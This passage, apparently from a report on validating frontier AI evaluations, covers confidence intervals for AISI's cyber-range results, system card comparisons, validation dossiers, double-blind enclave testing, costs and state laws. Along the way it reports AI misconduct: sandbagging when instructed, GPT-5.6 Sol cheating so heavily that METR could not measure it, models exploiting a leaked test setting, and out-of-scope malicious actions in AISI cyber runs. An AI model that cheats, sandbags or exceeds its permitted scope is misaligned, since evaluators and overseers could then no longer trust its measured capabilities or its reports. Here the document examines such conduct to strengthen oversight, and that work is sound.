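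The experiment shows an ability, not an inclination, because OpenAI gave the instruction. OpenAI's other tests found Astra more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The experiment's result is still directly relevant to the 41 bugs, but the text on self-improvement does not mention it. In a dossier, the limitation entry for the debugging test would cite the monitor's detection rate as evidence that the laboratory can only weakly check whether the model tried.

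### Conclusions by comparison in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic has often avoided absolute thresholds by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

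Such a comparison needs less from the method than a threshold does. Suppose the example laboratory has a reference model that scored 0.44 on the same 100 tasks on which the new model scored 0.42. The difficulty of these tasks is the same for both, so run noise is the main random error in the difference, with a standard error of 0.022. The upper limit of the new model's advantage is

−0.02 + 1.645 × 0.022 = 0.016.

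The laboratory could conclude that the new model is at most about 0.02 better on these tasks only if elicitation worked equally well on both models. It could not rule out that either model reaches the threshold.

A comparison of overall capability can also miss an advantage in one area. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is ahead of Fable 5 on some evaluations. The same post describes Opus 5 as weaker at cyber offence and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If that is right, the comparison holds where it matters most, but the evidence for this is the separate results in those two fields, since an overall ranking would not be enough.

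Any weakness in the assessment of the reference model also weakens the argument. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that becomes less sure about a reference model should revisit the conclusions that relied on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this, in which auditors would attach explicit assumptions to each finding and the finding would lapse automatically when an assumption no longer held.

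Comparisons between models also require accurate records of the settings. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the reported budget for one test from 1 million tokens to unlimited. Since the token budget can change a score considerably, an error like this could make the difference between two models look larger or smaller than it is. Anthropic's dated change log at least lets readers see what it corrected.

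### Ten attempts at one network

AISI published the counts for its results on Claude Mythos Preview, so readers can check more of them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported completions in 6 of 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

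AISI gives no confidence intervals for these rates. An exact interval shows how much ten attempts can establish. For 3 successes, its lower limit is the success rate *p* at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(3 or more successes in 10 attempts) = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.07.

The upper limit, 0.65, is the success rate at which three or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

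| Model | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence of improved ability. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to reliably detect a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

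AISI has other evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never completed it. Two results in the same direction are more convincing than one. The number of steps completed is also more informative than the number of full completions, but to use it, readers would need to know how much it varied between attempts.

AISI's charts show this variation as a shaded band from the worst run to the best. The band's width depends on the number of runs, which for three of the models drops from 15 to 5 once the budget exceeds 10 million tokens. If the results were normally distributed with a constant spread, that drop alone would narrow the band by about a third. AISI marks the drop with a dashed line, but a standard deviation or a confidence interval would be easier to compare.

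#### What the intervals cover

If the attempts are independent, the intervals describe how often the same checkpoint would complete the same range with the same scaffold and budget. They do not cover other networks, because one range is not enough to estimate how much success varies between networks.

Suppose success rates varied between networks as much as they vary between tasks in the example test, with a standard deviation of 0.35. For a result of 3 in 10, the standard error for a new network would be

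√(0.35² + 0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.38,

compared with 0.14 from run noise alone. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 0.35. A statement such as "Mythos Preview can take over 30% of corporate networks" would therefore have almost no support.

AISI concluded only that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has network access, and a few genuine successes are good evidence for that. AISI also calculates intervals where its data allow it. For the cyber time horizons in the May post, it did so by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs. It excluded its cyber ranges from those estimates because it had only two.

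### METR's report of a failed measurement

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to a statement of validity, because METR published three estimates of the model's time horizon, one for each way of treating its cheating, and endorsed none of them. There was no policy threshold to compare the estimates with.

METR also lists its access: the final version of the model and one with fewer safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's own scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Such a list helps readers judge what an evaluator could have noticed. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not compare Sol's signs of evaluation awareness with Astra's.

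METR discloses at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely reveals whether someone has softened or withheld negative findings. OpenAI evidently did not suppress the main negative finding, since the post reports the cheating, but readers can't rule out smaller changes.

The plain admission that the measurement failed also reached the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported the failure in its headline rather than leading with METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours.

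### Two tests compared with the dossier

The table compares the published accounts of OpenAI's debugging test and AISI's 32-step range with the parts of a dossier. Brackets show where each disclosure appears.

| Part of the dossier | OpenAI's debugging test | AISI's range |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and threshold | Partial (test description): names the High level but not the score required | Partial (range results): describes the attack but sets no threshold |
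| Tasks | Present (test description): 41 bugs and how long they took people | Present (range results): 32 steps; details in a separate paper |
| Elicitation | Partial (start of the capabilities assessment): general statement only | Partial (range results): 100 million tokens, and more would probably help |
| Precision | Absent from the text | Partial (range results and chart captions): counts of successes; worst and best runs |
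| Human reference | Partial (test description): hours to days | Partial (range results): an estimate of 20 hours |
| Grader error | Absent from the text | Absent from both posts |
| Interference | Partial (monitorability section): sandbagging under instruction | Absent from both posts |
| Limitations | Partial (test description and start of the assessment): scores are lower bounds | Present (implications): no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms |
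| Verdict on the method | Absent | Absent |
| Revalidation | Partial (start of the safety tests): older scores may not be comparable | Partial (both posts): a retested checkpoint; plans for defended ranges |

The limitations AISI reports could almost serve as dossier entries, because they state the direction of the error. Real networks with active defenders would be harder to attack, so the score overstates how well the model would do against them. The token limit, by contrast, makes the score too low. AISI can't say how large either error is, but its claim about weakly defended systems doesn't depend on knowing that.

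The missing verdicts matter more for OpenAI's conclusion than for AISI's. AISI's conclusion requires only that some of the successes were genuine, but OpenAI's requires that nine failures out of 41 reflect a lack of ability. A reader needs most of what is missing from the left-hand column to judge whether they do.

### What these documents do better than a laboratory file

A conventional validation file consists mostly of measurements, but system cards also describe what the model did during a test, which can reveal problems that precision calculations would miss. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model received five candidate proteins and had to identify those that would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one was correct each time. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a setting whose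 name included "single_true".

The scores on this test were also oddly low. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, while picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. If an answer counted only when it named exactly the right protein, the models may have failed mainly by naming none or several. A model that exploited the leak could then have gained 20 points without knowing any more biology.

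The cards also give reasons for their choice of test, which a laboratory normally doesn't have to do because its requirements come from a customer or regulator. OpenAI says it tests troubleshooting because it suspects that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, who would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. To prepare for the Critical level, it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity specialists. OpenAI calls its account of the obstacles a hypothesis, and outsiders can challenge it because it is published.

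Some of the most useful evidence in the Astra card comes from other organisations. AISI gave the model difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges and found malicious actions outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Robustness trials are meant to detect this kind of sensitivity to wording.

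Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. Statements that it might be in a test appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence in either direction, and OpenAI included that opinion in its system card. Some outside comment is published separately from system cards. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists reviews of companies' risk assessments, including Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research.

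Developers can also publish much faster than a laboratory can validate a method. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities within a day of reaching its conclusion. A dossier finished several months later would have been of little use to people who needed to tighten controls that week.

Speed can lead to errors. OpenAI corrected the Astra card's results on the medical benchmark HealthBench 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

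### Where the missing evidence belongs

A developer could reply that a system card is meant to report on a model, not to validate a method. Laboratory practice supports this defence, since a customer's test report does not normally include how the method was validated. Anthropic also divides its documents by purpose. Its system cards accompany each release and assess some dimensions of risk, particularly capabilities, while its Risk Reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, go further.

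A system card would become unreadable if it contained every experiment on every method. A testing laboratory's reports can also be short, but its customers can rely on them because auditors can inspect a separate validation file. If a developer leaves the validation evidence out of the card and has no such file, the evidence is missing. Anthropic's Risk Reports are not a natural place for it either, because they cover the company's risks at a particular time, while one test may be used for several generations of models.

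Most of the evidence, including the figures that carry over from one model to the next, belongs in a separate dossier for each method. The system card should contain the score, its interval and the other figures that the developer has to measure again for every model. The threshold belongs in both documents, because readers need it in the card to check the conclusion and in the dossier to check whether the developer set it before the test.

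This information is currently spread across several documents, so a reader who wants to follow one test over time has to piece together its history. OpenAI refers back to the GPT-5.6 system card when it discusses its doubts about two of its biology tests, and AISI leaves the details of its range to a separate paper.

For OpenAI's 41 bugs, a dossier could explain how the company chose them, how long each took to fix, how many attempts a model gets, who checks the answers and why it set the threshold where it did. The entry in the next system card could then be shorter, needing only the number of bugs solved, the upper limit, the threshold, any sign of sandbagging and the method's version number.

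## Who reviews the dossier, who may read it and what it costs

A laboratory that writes its own validation dossier is judging its own method, so outsiders must be able to inspect the evidence. Some of that evidence is too sensitive to publish, and someone has to pay for the work.

### Who produces and who checks each part

Kalkar and colleagues argue that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly does not establish that the method supports the claim. A team could follow the example test's written procedure exactly, agree with two other teams to within 0.01, and still measure programming skill rather than research ability.

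Their paper is about independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. It divides the work of proving validity among three kinds of body. Validation institutions, such as measurement institutes and academic laboratories, would run the studies and share protocols and test materials. IVOs would justify their choice of method for each question. A designation body, which decides who may act as an IVO, would inspect the work itself to judge whether that justification is good enough.

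The table adds the test's author and the model developer, and applies this division to a dossier.

| Body | What it contributes | What it should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the test | Definition of the construct, tasks, reference solutions, answer key | Whether the tasks represent the construct |
| Evaluator | Written method, elicitation log, results, limitations, statement of validity | Whether its own method is valid |
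| Model developer | Exact model version, variant with negligible refusals, serving details, known ways to raise the score | Changes to the threshold; what the evaluator publishes |
| Validation institution | Comparison between laboratories, stored reference models, planted shortcuts, second analysis of the raw data | Who may work as an evaluator |
| Accreditation or designation body | Inspection of the file and of sampled work; suspension of evaluators | The result for any one model |

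One organisation often fills several of these roles, and outside checks matter most when it does. OpenAI, for example, drew the 41 bugs in its debugging test from its own research, ran the test on its own model and interpreted the score.

Most of the bodies in the last two rows don't exist yet or have no mandate to do this work. Until that changes, evaluators could review one another's dossiers. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff, so these reviewers may miss the same problems as the people they review. An existing accreditation body could also inspect a dossier under ISO/IEC 17025, as happens in biometrics testing, but it might struggle to find an assessor who can judge whether a model was well elicited.

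Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to take proficiency tests, where possible without knowing which cases are tests. A validation institution could send several evaluators a set of ordinary models that includes a password-locked one, which hides an ability the institution knows about. If only one evaluator missed the ability, its staff might be at fault, but if all of them missed it using the same method, the method would be the more likely cause.

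### A reviewer's first pass

A reviewer with one day should begin with the entries most likely to overturn the verdict:

1. **The approved use.** Does the statement of validity allow the claim that somebody is making from the score?
2. **The date of the acceptance criteria.** Did an outside holder receive them before the first scored run?
3. **The gain from the last doubling of the token budget.** Is it within the limit, and did the laboratory measure it on the model in question?
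4. **The uncertainty budget.** Does it cover tasks, teams and the grader as well as run noise?
5. **The grader and shortcut checks.** What are the error rates, and do they come from this model's outputs?

In the example test, the first entry already rules out using the score to show that the model is below the threshold, and the third gives the reason.

The reviewer then checks the raw records, first recomputing the score from the list of 500 results, which takes minutes. Next, the reviewer draws 20 runs at random and traces each one from the transcript to the grader's mark to the recorded result. If 10% of the records were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error 88% of the time, but if 5% were wrong, it would do so only 64% of the time. The check can therefore reveal careless record-keeping, but a sample without errors is not enough to certify the score.

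The reviewer should read extra successful runs if the laboratory concludes that a model has reached the threshold, and extra failed runs if it concludes that the model has not. The reviewer should also see every run that the laboratory repeated or excluded, and ask for the raw results of a few discarded settings in the elicitation log. The laboratory should record the file's digital fingerprint before the reviewer chooses the sample, so that it cannot tidy the selected records unnoticed.

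Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body's own quality reviews cover a mix of randomly selected evaluations, high-consequence ones and those that drew complaints. Each evaluation would be accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or found materially deficient. If a conclusion was unsupported, the evaluator would have to reanalyse or retest at its own expense.

### What to publish and what to restrict

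The tasks have to stay restricted because publishing them would let developers train on them. Outputs and answer keys have to stay restricted where they contain hazardous detail, such as a working attack or a laboratory protocol. Model internals, including weights, raw reasoning and serving software, also have to stay restricted because they are trade secrets and could help someone copy a model or defeat its safeguards.

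The confidential annex needs separate compartments, because people who may read one part often should not read another. For example, the developer should not see the reporting tasks, and a rival developer's staff should not see the model's reasoning.

| Part of the file | Readers | Contents for the example test |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Intended use, threshold, criteria and their date, score, uncertainty budget, error rates, limitations, verdict |
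| Annex A: tasks | Evaluator, validation institution, reviewer | The 100 reporting tasks, answer key, reference solutions |
| Annex B: model | Developer, evaluator, reviewer | Raw reasoning, serving details, access to the variant with fewer safeguards |
| Annex C: hazards | Named people with security clearance or equivalent checks | Dangerous outputs, successful attacks on safeguards |
| Attestation | Everyone | A signed statement by someone who has read the summary and the annexes |

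Transcripts usually contain both the task and the model's reasoning, so only people entitled to read annexes A and B should see the full transcripts. The laboratory can describe the kind of material in each passage it withholds, explain why it withheld it, and keep the original.

The attestation should specify whether its signatory only read the dossier, recomputed the score or reran some tasks. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction for audits of AI companies. They propose four assurance levels, and at the lower ones auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them. An attestation might read: "I read the summary and all annexes of version 1.0 and recomputed the score from the raw results. I found nothing in the annexes that would change the verdict. I did not rerun the test." The attestation should also name whoever paid the signatory.

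Evaluators already commission narrower attestations. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an independent auditor examines METR's description of its evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025, including access controls and change management. Such a report can reassure developers about how METR runs its systems, but it does not cover whether a time horizon is accurate.

### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

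In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither side had to show the other its secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by AVERI, Google and their partners, describes how AVERI tested the model with private prompts.

The test relied on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The procedure has five main steps:

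1. One party starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties check the signed fingerprint against the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and its own code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out trade secrets, provided the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
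5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties agreed should get them.

The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the outputs. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software.

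The secrecy was weaker in practice than in the design. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to rewrite. Google's own services also signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running. The design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against a user, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That is probably true, but AVERI had to trust Google for part of the assurance.

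MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. Outsiders therefore cannot check AVERI's findings. AVERI took no payment for the work.

The example test would be harder to run this way. The pilot used one graphics processor, but Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters. Both parties also have to approve the code before it runs, so trying dozens of prompts and scaffolds would be very slow. The laboratory could do its tuning through an ordinary interface, which would expose only the tuning tasks, and save the enclave for the 100 reporting tasks. The laboratory would have to agree in advance that full transcripts may leave the enclave, because nobody could search for shortcuts without them.

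An enclave can also prove which model and test produced a score. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that lets users verify that they are interacting with the model an auditor checked. This would guard against substituted models and altered results, but it would not improve a poor test.

### What the validation would cost

The estimate below assumes that a run costs $10 at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average AISI reported, and $20 at twice that limit. It also assumes that skilled staff cost $100 an hour and that three outside teams each have one person working for four weeks. It excludes the cost of the original tasks and of any computing the model needs for its own experiments.

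| Work | Runs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full sessions several weeks apart | 1,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Three outside teams, 500 runs each | 1,500 | 480 | $63,000 |
| Robustness trial; people mark 40 disputed outputs | 800 | 40 | $12,000 |
| Budget check at double the token limit | 500 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Rewritten tasks and tasks disguised as ordinary work | 600 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Two stored models, 40 real jobs, human attempts at 25 tasks | 240 | 280 | $30,400 |
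| Two people each mark 110 outputs, at an hour per output | 0 | 220 | $22,000 |
| Reading 210 successes and 20 planted shortcuts, half an hour each | 0 | 115 | $11,500 |
| Two staff for 12 weeks: planning, analysis, writing | 0 | 960 | $96,000 |
| Outside reviewer for two weeks | 0 | 80 | $8,000 |
| Total | 4,640 | 2,175 | $268,900 |

Paying people accounts for about 80% of the total, so halving the number of runs would save less than 10%. If every run cost AISI's maximum of $60, or $120 for runs at double the budget, the total would be about $526,000. Task writing is the most uncertain part of the cost. Having a second group write 100 more tasks, to test whether the score depends on who writes them, would add $25,000 at $250 a task or $250,000 at $2,500 a task.

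The work would take about 12 weeks: one to approve the plan, three to reach agreements with the outside teams, four for them to build their environments and run the test, two for analysis and writing, and two for review. Three weeks may be too short for the agreements, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, were the main bottleneck in secure testing.

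Evaluators rarely get that long with a new model. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. MINT Research reports that the outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident spent six days on the company's premises. METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, but it covered much more than one test. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so a laboratory that started validating on a model's release day would probably finish after the next model was out.

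The full study therefore has to use earlier models. For a new one, the example laboratory needs 500 reporting runs and 500 runs for the budget check. Suppose an ordinary run takes six hours, a run at double the budget takes 12, and the laboratory can carry out 100 at once. The runs would then take

(500 × 6 + 500 × 12) / 100 = 90 hours,

which is too long for three days of access but fits into six. The 325 hours of marking and transcript reading can wait until access has ended. If the readers then find a loophole, however, the laboratory cannot rerun the affected tasks, so it should negotiate a short second period of access in advance.

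Sharing the dossier would spread the cost. If it served three models before models exceeded the test's range, the initial study would cost about $90,000 per model. But an evaluator that paid for the study and published the method would also help its competitors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, paid for by AI companies, that would reserve money for reusable methods and replication. Such a fund would suit validation studies because the evaluator would not have to recover the cost from the developer whose model it tests.

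### What state laws require

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, comes closest to requiring documented methods from evaluators. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not contain the phrase "documented methods", which Kalkar and colleagues use to summarise its requirements. A state agency has to set up a process for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. Under its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency has to consider failures to keep adequate documentation or follow appropriate standards.

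Designated IVOs will also submit annual reports that summarise their methodologies. They may redact trade secrets and material that threatens security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the originals for five years. A dossier's public summary could follow the same rule.

An applicant could satisfy the wording by listing its methods without showing that they are valid. The agency could ask for more when it writes its criteria, since the law requires it to consider existing standards, and ISO/IEC 17025 is an obvious candidate. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

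Illinois instead puts the duty on developers. From 2028, SB 315 will require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. The audits check compliance, so an auditor might confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised without checking whether those tests could support its conclusions. A dossier would give the auditor material for checking that too, and the estimated cost of $268,900 would be about 0.05% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer covered.

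Kalkar and colleagues report that an Ohio bill goes further and would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, which matters for revalidation.

BSA, a software industry group, called California's framework for IVOs premature even after amendments had removed provisions for the state to develop its own safety standards. The industry has an interest in lighter rules, but there are indeed no agreed standards for frontier evaluations. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests yet, but a weaker reason not to ask for evidence, because an agency can require an evaluator to justify its method without choosing the method.

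### Whether dossiers would become checklists

Kalkar and colleagues fear that a lucrative evaluation market will reduce the work to streamlined checklists, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The same could happen with dossiers. Evaluators would learn which entries reviewers look at, copy the wording of dossiers that passed, and measure whatever is cheapest to measure.

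This could happen with the example test's grader criterion, which sets no maximum error rate. A laboratory could find 40 errors in 100 outputs and still record a pass. A better criterion would limit the uncertainty the grader adds to the score, for instance to 0.02, so that a bad grader could fail.

The usual reply is that a dossier contains a verdict and raw data, and outsiders can dispute both. A checklist might record only that the example laboratory had calculated an uncertainty and tested a larger token budget. The dossier has to give the results, and the result of the larger-budget test makes the method unfit for its original purpose. A reviewer who doubts the combined uncertainty of 0.053 can recalculate most of it from the task scores and the teams' results.

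This reply is convincing only if somebody does the recalculation and can act on it, because unchecked raw data deters very little. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, with power to revoke accreditation. Recalculating scores in random inspections can expose false or careless entries, but every number in a file may be correct while the tasks measure the wrong capability. Detecting that requires the judgement of a specialist who is willing to argue about the construct.

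The designation body could monitor for lax review by publishing how often dossiers end in each verdict. If 50 dossiers in a row ended in a verdict of valid without restrictions, either reviewers would have stopped checking carefully or evaluation science would have improved greatly.
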